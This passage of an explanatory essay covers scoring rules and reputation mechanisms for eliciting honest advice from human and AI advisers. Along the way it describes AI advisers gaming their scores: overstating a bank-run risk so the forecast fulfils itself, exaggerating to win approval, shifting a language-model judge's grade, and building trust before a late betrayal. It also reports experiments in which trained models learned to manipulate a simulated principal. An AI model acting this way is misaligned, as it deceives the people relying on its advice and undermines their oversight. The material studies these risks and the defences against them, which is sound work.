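Subtracting the score of a reference forecast makes this worse. If the reference is a base rate of 60%, an honest adviser's expected advantage is the squared difference between the project's chance of success and 60%. This is 0.01 for a project with a 70% chance, 0.16 for one certain to succeed and 0.36 for one certain to fail.

### Shares in the project

A decision scoring rule scores a recommendation together with a forecast of its result, when the principal follows the recommendation. Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a rule proper if the adviser can expect no better score than it gets by recommending the action that is best for the principal and forecasting honestly. One of the simplest is

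s = m·y − m²/2,

where y is the value of the result to the principal and m is the value the adviser told her to expect. Higher scores are better here. If the true expected value is μ, the adviser's expected score is

mμ − m²/2 = μ²/2 − (m − μ)²/2.

The second term is smallest when the adviser reports m = μ, so honesty is best. The adviser then expects μ²/2, which increases with the value of the project (as long as values aren't negative), so it also does best by recommending the best project. For the foundation, let y be 1 if the project meets its target and 0 if it doesn't:

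| Chance of success | Expected Brier loss | Expected s |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.245 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.5 |

For yes/no results, s is half the earlier training reward (correctness minus the Brier score), with the project's success in place of a correct answer. An adviser gains nothing by recommending a hopeless project with a 0% forecast.

Oesterheld and Conitzer interpret such rules as selling the adviser shares in the principal's project. Suppose a whole share pays $1 if the project succeeds, and the foundation sells it in tiny slices at a rising price. The price starts near zero and reaches 70 cents per share when the adviser owns 70% of a share. An adviser that believes the project has a 70% chance of success will stop buying there, so its purchase reveals its belief. It has paid 24.5 cents for a stake worth 49 cents on average, so its expected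 profit is 24.5 cents. Since it owns part of the project, it also wants the project to succeed.

They prove that, apart from some edge cases, every proper decision scoring rule works like this. The principal may give some shares away and choose how fast the price rises. But the adviser must never hold a negative number of shares, and the prices must not depend on which action it recommends. If shares in tutoring schemes were cheaper than shares in vaccination drives, the adviser might recommend a tutoring scheme just to get the cheaper shares.

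If we draw a proper scoring rule as a convex curve, as we did earlier, the curve's slope is the number of shares the adviser owns. A proper decision scoring rule therefore needs a convex curve that never slopes downwards. The Brier score's curve slopes downwards below 50%, where the adviser in effect owns a negative share and benefits from failure.

Under this rule, an adviser that says 70% loses 24.5 cents when the project fails. The foundation can avoid negative payments by adding 50 cents to every score. This doesn't change the incentives, because the adviser gets the 50 cents whatever it recommends.

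### What the adviser has no reason to reveal

Shares in the result reward the adviser for revealing the best action and its expected value. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no proper decision scoring rule can strictly reward honesty about anything else in the forecast of the result. With a yes/no target, the expected value is the probability of success, so it gives the whole forecast. With more than two possible results, the adviser could report the right expected value and be wrong about the rest of the forecast without reducing their expected reward.

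To see why, suppose the foundation cares about the number of children reached. A steady project will certainly reach 3,000 children, and a risky one will reach either 6,000 or none, with equal probability. The adviser must expect the same score for honestly recommending either. If the risky project had a higher expected score, the adviser would also recommend it over a steady project that reached slightly more than 3,000.

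A third project is equally likely to turn out like the steady one or like the risky one. An honest forecast for it gives a 25% chance of reaching no children, a 50% chance of 3,000 and a 25% chance of 6,000. The average is again 3,000, so the expected score for honesty must again be the same. If giving this forecast falsely for the steady project lowered the adviser's expected score, giving it for the risky project would have to raise the score, because the two expected scores must average to the one for the third project. The adviser would then have a reason to lie about the risky project. A proper rule therefore cannot penalize the false forecast for either project.

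A foundation can't reliably learn the risk that a project will reach nobody this way, but it could split the work between two advisers. The first recommends a project and receives shares. Once the choice is final, the second forecasts the full range of results and receives an ordinary proper score. The second adviser can't affect the choice, so has no reason to prefer predictable projects. But if the second adviser knows something that should change the recommendation, the foundation will learn it too late.

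### Measuring the goal, and luck

The adviser maximises whatever the foundation measures as y. If y measures only whether a project met its target, the adviser will recommend the project with the easiest target. To choose well between vaccination and tutoring, the foundation needs to measure the effects of both on a common scale of benefit, including any harm they do and any effects after the two years end.

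Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, objects that people often struggle to specify what they value, and that the method can fail if the outcome changes the principal's values or her ability to report honestly. With shares, however, the principal doesn't have to value every possible outcome beforehand, because she can wait and rate the one that happens. But then the adviser gains by recommending projects whose results will look good to her, even if other projects would do more good.

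Luck also affects single results far more than the quality of the advice does. An adviser who recommends a 70% project scores 0.455 if it succeeds and −0.245 if it fails, but recommending a 70% project instead of a 60% one raises the average score by only 0.065. If two advisers handled separate decisions, with one always recommending 70% projects and the other 60% ones, the foundation would need about 280 independent decisions from each to detect the difference (with the same 5% test and 80% power as before).

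The score also depends on which projects were available. An average of 0.125 might come from perfect advice in a year with no good applicants or from poor advice in a year with many. The foundation can correct for this by assigning decisions to advisers at random, so that each adviser gets about the same mix of projects. It can't do so by rewarding an adviser's lead over a reference forecast, because that would bring back the preference for failing projects.

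### Several advisers, and why none may profit from failure

Traders in a prediction market can profit from a price that is too high by betting against the event. This is useful when nobody can influence the outcome, but causes problems when the market guides a decision.

Suppose one adviser gives the drive an 80% chance of success, and everyone gives the tutoring scheme 50%. A second adviser has learned that the vaccine supplier is about to go bankrupt, and believes the drive has only a 40% chance. If the second adviser can pay 20 cents for a bet that returns $1 when the drive fails, the bet is worth 60 cents to it, but only if the foundation funds the drive. It therefore has a reason to keep quiet about the supplier until the foundation has committed to the drive. If it instead owns a share that pays $1 when the funded project succeeds, revealing the news raises the share's value from 40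 to 50 cents, because the foundation will switch to the tutoring scheme.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this applies generally. If a method leads the principal to the best action, and the other advisers' reports leave open what an adviser might still reveal, that adviser's payments must form a proper decision scoring rule. So no adviser may bet against the project. The proof assumes that the advisers start from the same prior and differ only in their private evidence.

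The drawback is that the foundation can't pay advisers according to how much they change its mind. An adviser must get the same expected score for any two pieces of evidence that lead to the same expected value, even if one overturns the decision and the other adds nothing new. An adviser that agrees with everyone else still makes money from its shares. The best remedy Oesterheld and Conitzer see is to estimate beforehand how much each adviser's information will be worth and to give shares in proportion. That requires the foundation to judge its advisers before consulting them, though earlier track records could help.

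### A small bonus for accuracy

A principal who knows that her options differ clearly in value can also reward an accurate forecast of the full range of results. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) scale both the value of the result and an ordinary proper score from 0 to 1, then reward the adviser with the value plus a small weight times the proper score. If every two actions differ in expected value by more than the weight, the adviser does best by giving forecasts that lead the principal to the best action and by forecasting that action's results honestly.

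Suppose a steady project will certainly reach half of a district's children. A risky one has a 30% chance of reaching none, a 30% chance of reaching half and a 40% chance of reaching all, so it reaches 55% on average. On a quadratic score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an honest forecast scores 1 for the steady project and, on average, 0.67 for the risky one. The adviser's total is the average share of children reached plus the forecast score multiplied by a weight. With a weight of 0.2, the totals are 0.70 for the steady project and 0.68 for the risky one, so the adviser prefers the steady project even though it reaches fewer children on average. With a weight of 0.04, which is less than the gap of 0.05 between the projects, the totals are 0.54 and 0.58, so the adviser prefers the risky one.

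Boeken and colleagues suggest that a principal might know of such a gap when she is considering a risky operation or a bold marketing campaign, but someone who depends on an adviser will often not know how far apart her options are. Even then, the bonus can never exceed the weight, so it can't tempt the adviser to recommend an action that is worse by more than the weight. A weight of 0.02 limits the loss to two percentage points of the value scale, but it also gives the adviser very little reason to take care over the details.

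### Scoring two advisers against each other

Hudson's solution is to make two advisers compete. Both forecast the results of every option. The foundation uses the more optimistic forecast for each option and picks the option that looks best. Each adviser then receives its own proper score for that option minus the other's score. If one adviser steers the foundation towards a predictable project, both proper scores improve equally, so neither adviser gains.

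Suppose both advisers know that the drive has a 70% chance and the tutoring scheme 10%. If the first says 5% for the drive, the foundation still relies on the other's 70% and funds the drive, and the first expects to lose by 0.42. If the first says 90% for the tutoring scheme, the foundation funds the scheme, and the first expects to lose by 0.64 to a second adviser that honestly said 10%. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the foundation picks the best option and both advisers are honest about that option. They have no reason to lie about the other options, but not much reason to be careful about them.

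Compared with shares, this method can elicit the full range of results. The principal only has to say which set of forecasts she prefers, without putting a number on any result. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes and advisers alike, only such zero-sum rules can achieve this.

But the proof assumes that both advisers have the same information. Suppose again that only one adviser knows about the supplier's bankruptcy. The informed adviser gives the drive 40%, the other gives it 70%, and both give the tutoring scheme 50%. The foundation trusts the higher forecast and funds the drive, which is the worse choice. The informed adviser expects to win by 0.09 and has no reason to correct its rival, because it profits if the drive fails. Oesterheld and Conitzer's ban on betting against the project prevents this.

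The assumption is more plausible when both forecasts come from the same AI model. Hudson tested this in a simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes, where the training deliberately let models learn to influence which action the simulated principal chose. Models trained on their own accuracy got better at forecasting the outcomes of chosen actions, but their forecasts across all actions got worse and the principal's results stopped improving. Models trained on the zero-sum score kept improving on both. Zero-sum training also removed manipulation that models had already learned. It worked best when the two forecasts came from the same model with different parts randomly switched off, so they differed slightly. These results are encouraging, but the simulated world was very simple, and two forecasts from one model will share most of its mistakes.

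### When research is costly

An adviser with a tiny share in the project it recommends would rather recommend a good project than a bad one, but it won't spend much to find out which is which. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems* looks for the payment rule with the smallest worst-case regret when a company doesn't know what its experts could find out or what the research would cost them. Regret is how much worse off the company is than if it knew everything the experts know about the research and could order it at cost.

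With one expert, the company minimizes its worst-case regret by paying half of the profit. Suppose research would raise the expected profit by $10,000. If the company pays a 20% share and the research is free, it gives away $2,000 unnecessarily. If the research costs just over $2,000, the expert won't do it, and the company misses out on nearly $8,000. A larger share increases the first loss and reduces the second. At 50%, the two are equal, so the worst-case regret is $5,000.

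With n experts, the best rule pays each of them 1/(n + 1) of the profit, and the regret can reach n/(n + 1) of the value of the ideal research. With five experts, each would get a sixth of the profit, and the company could lose five-sixths of that value. This guarantee is weak, but no other rule has a better one unless the company knows more. The guarantee also holds only if the experts settle on a good equilibrium, because each may decide to do nothing if the others do nothing.

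These contracts pay a fixed share, so they don't reward accurate forecasts. The company measures profit against what it would have expected without any research, so an expert may owe money after a bad result. The contracts therefore don't work for experts who can't or won't pay. A foundation's projects make no profit, so it would have to put a dollar value on vaccinated children and pay the adviser half of any improvement, which few donors would accept.

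### Forecasts that change the outcome

So far, a forecast has affected results only by influencing which project the foundation funds. But a published forecast can also change a project's result directly, for example if donors withdraw after reading that the project will probably fail. Researchers call such forecasts performative.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts the chance of a run on a bank. Readers withdraw money if the forecast alarms them. If the AI publishes a probability p, the true chance becomes

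f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

A forecast is honest if it is still correct after publication, so that f(p) = p. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all meet this condition. The difference between 10% and 90% matters enormously to the bank's customers, but both forecasts have an expected Brier loss of 0.09.

The AI can score even better by being dishonest. If it announces that a run is certain, the true chance of a run rises to 94.6%, and the AI's expected loss is only 0.054, the lowest possible for any forecast. An AI optimizing only its Brier score would therefore overstate the danger and very probably cause the run.

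Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule always prevents this. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never exactly honest, unless it is at the edge of the scale. The error is small when the forecast has little influence on the outcome. Suppose the drive would have a 60% chance of success after an honest forecast, and every ten points added to the forecast raise the true chance by two points. The adviser gets the best expected Brier score by saying 63%, which makes the true chance about 61%. In simulations with five possible outcomes and random influence, the average straight-line distance between the forecast probabilities and the true ones was 0.10.

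For yes/no questions, they show that special scoring rules can make the error as small as the principal likes. But these rules are hardly practical, because they make accuracy vastly more important at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a model of yes/no forecasts and finds a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation.

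Developers can also keep the score and change how a model learns. If training treats past outcomes as fixed and adjusts only the forecasts to match them, the model gets no reward for influencing events. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeating this training leads to honest forecasts under suitable conditions. In the bank example, the model might settle on 10% or 90%, depending on where it started, but the training wouldn't push it to announce that a run is certain.

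Sometimes an adviser has no honest forecast to give, because people's response to any forecast would make it wrong. Boeken and colleagues give a Covid-19 example. If the forecast is for many cases, the government imposes social distancing and there are few cases, and if the forecast is for few, the government does nothing and there are many. They recommend asking for one forecast with distancing and another without it, since both can be correct. These are again conditional forecasts, so the principal has to make sure that the adviser doesn't gain by steering her choice.

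Conditional forecasts solve the problem only if the forecast has no effect on the outcome except through the named action. If donors read that the vaccination drive has a 30% chance of success "if funded" and withdraw their support, the forecast has still changed its own outcome. The foundation can prevent this by keeping the forecast from donors and project staff until the question resolves.

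## What changes when the adviser wants its advice followed?

An adviser may care about more than its score. It may earn a commission on what the principal buys, or belong to the department that will get the money. If the adviser is an AI system, its training may have rewarded it whenever users accepted its recommendations.

In the earlier example, ordering supplies early saves the foundation $4,000 if the vaccination drive succeeds and wastes $6,000 if it fails, so it makes sense only above a 60% chance of success. The foundation will learn how the drive turned out whether or not it orders early, so it can always score the forecast. Suppose the supplier pays the adviser a commission on early orders, which the adviser values as much as 0.04 Brier points, and the foundation orders early whenever the adviser says 60% or more. An adviser that believes the chance is 45% will then say 60%, because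 the lie worsens its expected score by only 0.15² = 0.0225. The foundation loses $1,500 on average by believing it. Any adviser that believes the chance is between 40% and 60% has the same reason to say 60%.

### Cancelling the adviser's stake

Boutilier, in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a company that asks a division head how likely a new product is to sell well. The head will gain influence if the company develops the product, and so has a reason to exaggerate. Boutilier proposes a compensation rule, which pays the expert a proper score minus whatever the expert gains from the resulting decision. The deduction cancels the gain, leaving only the proper score. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal for such an expert has this form.

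In the example, the foundation would deduct 0.04 points whenever it orders early. It only has to promise to deduct whatever the adviser gains from its decision, and let the adviser check afterwards what it decided. It doesn't have to reveal its 60% threshold. If the supplier takes back the commission when the drive fails, the foundation should make the deduction only when the drive succeeds.

But the adviser may refuse these terms. If it expects the foundation to order early without any advice, it would rather say nothing and keep the whole commission. The foundation can instead pay the adviser 0.04 points whenever it doesn't order. This adds 0.04 to every payment, so the incentives stay the same, but the adviser no longer loses by taking part (provided the basic score is never negative). The foundation may have to pay as much as the adviser's whole stake in the decision. That is reasonable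 for a small commission, but not if the adviser stands to gain $50,000 from a decision that can save the foundation only $4,000. Boutilier therefore recommends choosing advisers whose interests are small or already close to the principal's.

The foundation also has to know what the adviser gains. Suppose it knows each gain only to within a range of width δ. Boutilier shows that if it always deducts the figure at the same point in the range, such as the bottom, the adviser can gain at most δ by lying. If the foundation's errors can go in different directions, the limit is 2δ. Under the Brier score, a lie of x lowers the adviser's expected score by x², so with a range of 0.01 the adviser could gain from a lie of up to ten percentage points. The lie does harm only when it moves the report across the threshold, so Boutilier suggests a score that curves most sharply there. The extra weight near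 60% that we considered earlier would do this.

### Setting the bar above the threshold

Often a principal can't reduce the adviser's reward when its advice is followed. For example, the company that trained an AI system may have already fixed the system's rewards, so the principal can only decide whether to approve what it proposes. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) shows that she can still make the right decisions if she raises her threshold for approval by exactly the amount the adviser is willing to exaggerate.

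An adviser that believes 60% can afford to say 80%, because the lie costs 0.20² = 0.04, which is what the order is worth to it. So the foundation should order only when the adviser says 80% or more:

| Adviser's belief | Cost of saying 80% | Best report | Does the foundation order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0900 | 50% | No |
| 59% | 0.0441 | 59% | No |
| 61% | 0.0361 | 80% | Yes |
| 70% | 0.0100 | 80% | Yes |
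| 85% | none (an honest 85% is enough) | 85% | Yes |

The foundation orders exactly when the adviser believes the chance is above 60%, although every adviser whose belief is between 60% and 80% exaggerates. The foundation doesn't need to estimate how many drives are promising, because the bar doesn't depend on it. The bar does depend on the scoring rule, and would be about 73% if the order were worth 0.04 on the logarithmic scale. In general, the bar is the report at which the 60% adviser's expected loss in score (the Bregman divergence) equals the value of approval.

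The foundation doesn't need a sharp bar either. It could refuse every report below 70% and steadily raise the chance of ordering from zero at 70% to certainty at 80%. Under the Brier score, this sorts the cases just as well. With a gentler slope, though, some advisers would stop short of reporting 80%, and the foundation would wrongly refuse some of their orders.

Inflated reports still damage the record. If beliefs between 60% and 80% are equally common, only about 70% of the drives that get a report of exactly 80% will succeed. The foundation might conclude that the adviser is overconfident and raise the bar to 90%. It would then turn down every drive with a true chance between 60% and 70%, because their advisers would lose too much score by reporting 90%. Other people may also use the number, such as the clinician in Lovén and Tarkoma's example, who reads a triage score and needs the true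 probability rather than a yes or no. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that if a principal's only tool is approval, any way of sorting the cases gives some advisers a reason to misreport. Charging for approval, as Boutilier does, would restore honest reports but wouldn't improve the decisions.

The method stops working if the adviser values approval too much. An adviser that believes the probability is 60% lowers its expected score by 0.40² = 0.16 if it claims 100%, the highest probability it can report. If approval is worth 0.25 to the adviser, it will claim 100% even when its belief is just over 50%, so no approval threshold can exclude it. The foundation could order only 64% of the time when the adviser reports 100%, which would reduce the expected value of approval from that claim to 0.16. But it would then randomly refuse 36% of the good cases. The logarithmic score avoids this problem because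 a false claim of certainty risks an infinite loss.

The foundation also has to know how much the adviser values approval. With the bar at 80%, an adviser that values approval at 0.01 will exaggerate by up to ten points, so it gets approval when its actual belief is at least 70%. An adviser that values approval at 0.09 will exaggerate by up to thirty points, so it gets approval when its belief is at least 50%. For an AI system, this value depends on how much its training rewarded getting permission to act relative to being accurate, and the principal may have no way to find that out.

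The calculation also requires a score for every forecast, including those the principal rejects. This is possible for the supplies but not for funding, where the foundation would again need a lottery or some other way to score rejected options.

### When the adviser can influence its own grade

The advice may also affect how the principal judges the result. Suppose that after two years the foundation asks a language model to decide whether the drive "strengthened local health services", and gives it the adviser's original report along with the project's files. If the report says low attendance in the rainy season is normal, the model may judge the attendance figures more favorably.

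Della Penna argues that a report may influence the decision as much as the principal likes, but should affect the evidence used to grade it only through that decision. In one example, a company asks for advice on moving its computer systems and hires one of the advisers to do the work. A badly designed process would have one language model read the advice, choose a plan, judge whether it worked and set the payment. In a better process, the company stores the reports, chooses a plan using all of them, and later pays the chosen adviser according to system logs, hidden tests or an outside audit.

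Some influence may remain, and Della Penna calculates how much it can weaken the incentive to be honest. The calculation uses four quantities:

- γ is the honest margin, the amount by which honesty beats the best lie in expected payment when the report can't affect its own grade.
- L is the largest difference that the grade can make to the payment.
- ε is the leakage, the most by which the report can shift the probability of any result of the grading, once the decision is made.
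- D is the most that the adviser can gain from changing the decision.

Leakage can lower the expected payment for honesty by up to Lε and raise the payment for a lie by the same amount, so it can reduce the honest margin by up to 2Lε. Honesty therefore remains the best choice if

γ > D + 2Lε.

Suppose the payment varies by up to $100 with the grade, the honest margin is $12, and the adviser can gain $5 from the decision. With a leakage of 0.03, the right-hand side is $5 + $6 = $11, which is below the margin, so the adviser still earns more by being honest. With a leakage of 0.04, it is $13, and honesty is no longer guaranteed to earn more. The foundation can restore the guarantee by doubling all its payments, which raises the margin to $24 but the right-hand side to only $21, because the adviser's interest in the decision stays at $5.

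Raising the payments doesn't help if the adviser has too much influence over the judge, because it increases the rewards for honesty and for manipulating the judge in the same proportion. With a leakage of 0.07, the possible loss from leakage alone is $14, which is more than the $12 margin. Doubling the payments changes these to $28 and $24. In this example, no payment can guarantee honesty once the leakage reaches 0.06.

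The principal has to reduce the leakage itself. She could pick half the cases at random and grade them on evidence that the adviser can't influence. If this evidence were equally informative, the leakage would fall from 0.07 to 0.035, and doubling the payments would then be enough. There should be almost no leakage when an auditor counts vaccinated children without seeing the forecast, which is another reason to prefer plain, countable targets.

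These results are theoretical, and Della Penna leaves measuring leakage in real systems to future work. Leakage may be hard to measure from outside. Testing a few suspicious phrases on a language model judge can reveal large leaks, but it can't rule out that other phrases would work.

### When a good record is worth betraying

An adviser that expects the foundation to consult it again has a reason to be honest beyond any reward for single forecasts, because a lie puts its valuable track record at risk. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studies a decision-maker who is unsure about an adviser's motives and can judge them only by the adviser's conduct. The adviser becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. Even a hostile adviser therefore has a reason to tell the truth on small matters, until the stakes are high enough to make betraying the decision-maker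 worthwhile.

A simple version of the calculation shows when that happens. Let v be what each later consultation is worth to a trusted adviser, and let d be the weight it gives to the next consultation relative to this one, including the chance that there won't be one. If the foundation would notice a betrayal at once and never return, honesty pays as long as the extra gain from betrayal is less than

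vd/(1 − d).

With v = $100 and d = 0.98, this comes to $4,900. The adviser will mislead the foundation about any decision that offers the adviser more than that, and will be honest about the rest.

But the foundation waits two years for results. If it consults the adviser every week, a dishonest adviser can collect its usual fee 104 more times before anyone has grounds for complaint. The fees it could lose after that are worth only about $600 today. A single bad result is also weak evidence of dishonesty. If the foundation has only a one-in-five chance of recognising that the advice was dishonest, the expected loss deterring the adviser falls to about $120.

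It shrinks further when the relationship is about to end. An adviser that expects only one more consultation has at most $98 to lose, even if the foundation would notice immediately. An AI model that is about to be withdrawn is in this position, though its developer may still have a reputation to protect. The calculation also assumes that the adviser values later consultations, which is a reasonable assumption for a consulting firm but an uncertain one for an AI system.

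Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) study how reputation affects the handling of a source of secret intelligence. They write that in models of this kind, early trust-building is typically followed by exploitation. An adviser's record may therefore be most successful just before the adviser betrays the people who rely on it.

### Why more of the same record doesn't help

Suppose the foundation starts with an 80% probability that its new adviser is honest and competent, a 10% probability that it is careless, and a 10% probability that it is competent but biding its time. After 200 small decisions, the adviser has an excellent record. A careless adviser would almost never have produced one, so the foundation can dismiss that possibility. But an honest adviser and one biding its time would both have told the truth about every small decision, so by Bayes' rule the odds between them stay at 8 to 1. With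 carelessness ruled out, the probability that the adviser is biding its time rises from 10% to about 11%, and another 2,000 small decisions wouldn't change it.

Only a decision on which the two would behave differently can help. If an adviser biding its time would take a certain opportunity half the time, honest advice on that occasion doubles the odds to 16 to 1. But such opportunities are rare, the foundation may not be able to tell whether the advice was honest, and the adviser may be waiting for something bigger. (It might also be honest only on questions that it expects somebody to score.)

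A record without outcomes shows even less. Luo and Wolitzky (2024), in *Marginal Reputation*, study observers who see what somebody did but not the private information behind it. These observers can learn how often the person takes each action, but not necessarily how the actions relate to that information. The foundation might know, for example, that its adviser has opposed 30% of proposals, as an honest adviser would, but not whether the adviser thought those proposals were bad. Luo and Wolitzky find that in some situations the pattern of actions is still enough to support a reputation, but a principal can't assume this.

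### Limiting what a record entitles an adviser to

If the record can't rule out a late betrayal, the principal can try to make one unprofitable by refusing to rely on a single adviser for any decision where the adviser would gain more from betrayal than it would lose. If a dishonest recommendation can earn the adviser a tenth of a grant, a deterrent of $600 covers only grants below $6,000. If the foundation could notice a betrayal at once, the deterrent would be $4,900, enough to cover grants of up to $49,000. Quick checks such as milestones therefore produce an early score and also raise the amount that the foundation can safely entrust to the adviser.

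Above the limit, the foundation could ask for agreement from a second adviser that gains nothing from the decision. Two copies of one AI model wouldn't meet this condition, because whatever led one to favour a bad project would probably lead the other to favour it too.

A principal might also start with small decisions and raise the stakes as the record grows. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) derives rising stakes, rather than assuming them, when the two sides' interests may conflict strongly. In its model, however, the person receiving the advice privately knows how far those interests conflict, so the result doesn't apply directly to an adviser with hidden motives. Starting small can still expose an impatient adviser before much is at stake. A patient one will wait for larger decisions before misleading the principal, and is most dangerous when the stakes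 stop rising. The foundation therefore needs to cap the stakes as well as raise them slowly.

### Accepting only moderate reports

The principal can also limit how far any one report moves her. Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, assume that the adviser reports its belief truthfully with a known probability α and might otherwise report anything. The principal chooses the policy with the best worst-case result. They prove that this policy always amounts to a trust region, a set of reported beliefs that she takes at face value. She replaces any report outside the region with the closest one inside it, measured by how much the difference matters to her decision.

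In their example, a doctor has to decide whether to send a patient for more tests. Half of such patients are sick, and the doctor and an AI system each have independent evidence about this one. Both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and every probability from 0% to 100% is equally likely to be the AI's honest belief. The formula they derive gives these trust regions:

| Probability that the AI is truthful | Reports the doctor accepts as stated |
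|---|---|
| 50% or less | None |
| 75% | 36% to 64% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |

If there is a 75% chance that the AI is truthful, the doctor should treat its report of a 95% chance of illness as if it were 64%. If her own evidence puts the chance at 30%, combining it with 64% gives 43%, so she doesn't order the tests. Taking the AI's 95% at face value would have raised the chance to 89%. Clipping extreme reports in this way works because a malicious adviser would choose them to do the most damage, while an honest one would make them only occasionally. The drawback is that the doctor also discounts an honest AI's reports when they are most informative.

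Clipping gives a principal much less protection when her choice is yes-or-no and she has no evidence of her own. The foundation orders early whether it hears 61% or 99%, so a malicious adviser can do just as much harm by saying 61%. Dworczak and Smolin show that in this case the best policy is generally to trust every report or none. If all beliefs from 0% to 100% are equally likely in the supplies decision, the foundation gains $800 on average by following an honest adviser and loses $1,800 by following a malicious one. It should follow the advice only if the probability that the adviser is honest is above 1,800/2,600, or 69%. Ordering half the supplies wouldn't change this figure, because it would halve both the gain and the loss.

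An adviser can be much less trustworthy and still be useful when there are many possible answers. Suppose a machine has a fault in one of ten parts, all equally likely, and an adviser knows which. If it tells the truth only 20% of the time and otherwise names a wrong part, it is still right twice as often as a random guess, so a mechanic should inspect the part it names first. With only two parts, the same adviser would be wrong 80% of the time. If the mechanic began inspecting the other part instead, a malicious adviser could respond by telling the truth.

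All these rules assume a known probability of honesty, which a record of small decisions can't establish. The probability may also differ from one decision to the next. If an adviser tells the truth 199 times and lies the 200th time because the stakes are high enough, it has been honest 99.5% of the time. A foundation that used this figure for the 200th decision would trust almost any report, even though the adviser is lying in that one.

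## Does a good record on checkable questions justify trust in other advice?

The foundation will also want advice it can't score, such as whether to spend the next twenty years on vaccination or on schools, or why its last three projects failed. A record of scored forecasts helps it judge this advice only if the skill behind the record carries over to such questions.

### Political experts, intelligence analysts and volunteers

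In a project that ran for almost 20 years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political experts to divide ten points among three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. According to a review of Tetlock's later book *Superforecasting*, 284 experts made 82,361 predictions. About 15% of the events that they gave little or no chance of happening did happen.

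*Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of Tetlock's 2005 book, explains that the experts Tetlock studied barely did better at forecasting than someone who gave every outcome one chance in three, though they typically had a doctorate and 12 years of experience. They beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates but lost to simple rules that assumed recent trends would continue. They did no better in their own field than outside it. Their style of thinking made more difference. "Foxes", who combine many small considerations and change their minds readily, did better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything.

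Tetlock and colleagues have since objected to the popular version of this result, in which a chimp throwing darts would have done as well as the experts. Collins adds the economist Bryan Caplan's complaint that the format favoured the chimp. It didn't allow absurd answers, such as growth of a million per cent, so the experts got no credit for ruling them out. The experts also had little at stake when they filled in the survey.

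Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, found far better results among people who forecast for a living. They collected forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that 15 analysts in a Canadian government unit made between 2005 and 2011. For example, one analyst gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Two experts from outside the unit worked out what had happened. The 1,514 forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.074, and 94% were on the right side of 50%. In Murphy's split, uncertainty was 0.240, discrimination 0.182 and calibration error 0.016. The analysts were underconfident, especially on hard and important questions.

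Mandel and Barnes calculate that these forecasts explained 76% of the variance in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best of Tetlock's experts. But the two groups answered different questions. Tetlock chose the questions for his experts, while the analysts chose what to forecast, and it is usually safe to predict that a war won't start within six months. Someone who simply expected no change might also have scored well. Unlike Tetlock's experts, the analysts also had to defend their forecasts to managers and usually consulted colleagues first, so their record reflects the organisation as much as the individuals.

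The research arm of the US intelligence community funded the largest test of volunteers, a series of tournaments from 2011 to 2015 in which five university teams competed to forecast world events. The winner, the Good Judgment Project, collected over a million forecasts on more than 500 events. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) analysed the first two years, in which 743 participants made over 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. Participants' accuracy was surprisingly consistent across questions, which would be unlikely if success were mostly luck.

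Each year the project put its top 2% into elite teams and called them superforecasters. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that these forecasters stayed highly accurate year after year. This is good evidence of lasting skill, though their accuracy also reflects the benefit of working with other excellent forecasters. The project's experiments found that people did better in teams than alone.

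These results don't show that superforecasters beat specialists. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the evidence, found surprisingly few studies that compare the two. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. The review also calls it a misconception that superforecasters outperformed intelligence analysts by 30%.

### AI systems catch up

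In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. Besides Cassi's system, it could not statistically distinguish entries from xAI and Google DeepMind from the superforecasters. The p-values for these entries were between 0.14 and 0.16, so a gap at least this large would appear about one time in seven even if the entries were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. These results are compatible with both parity and a modest human lead.

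Cassi's system had also become the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute considers market questions a better test of judgement than questions generated from data series, where looking up a lot of numbers helps. On data-series questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in the preliminary results.

The comparison is still indirect because the superforecasters last took part in 2024, and the institute warns that the comparison gets less reliable with time. The confidence intervals of many entries also overlap substantially, which suggests parity more than an AI lead. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which should provide a much cleaner comparison.

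People and AI systems answer the same questions in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with about fifty questions. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places. The Hindustan Times reported that AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in the summer cup, which ended in September. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. One developer in Texas built the winning system, which he estimates took him less than 150 hours. It beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million in total.

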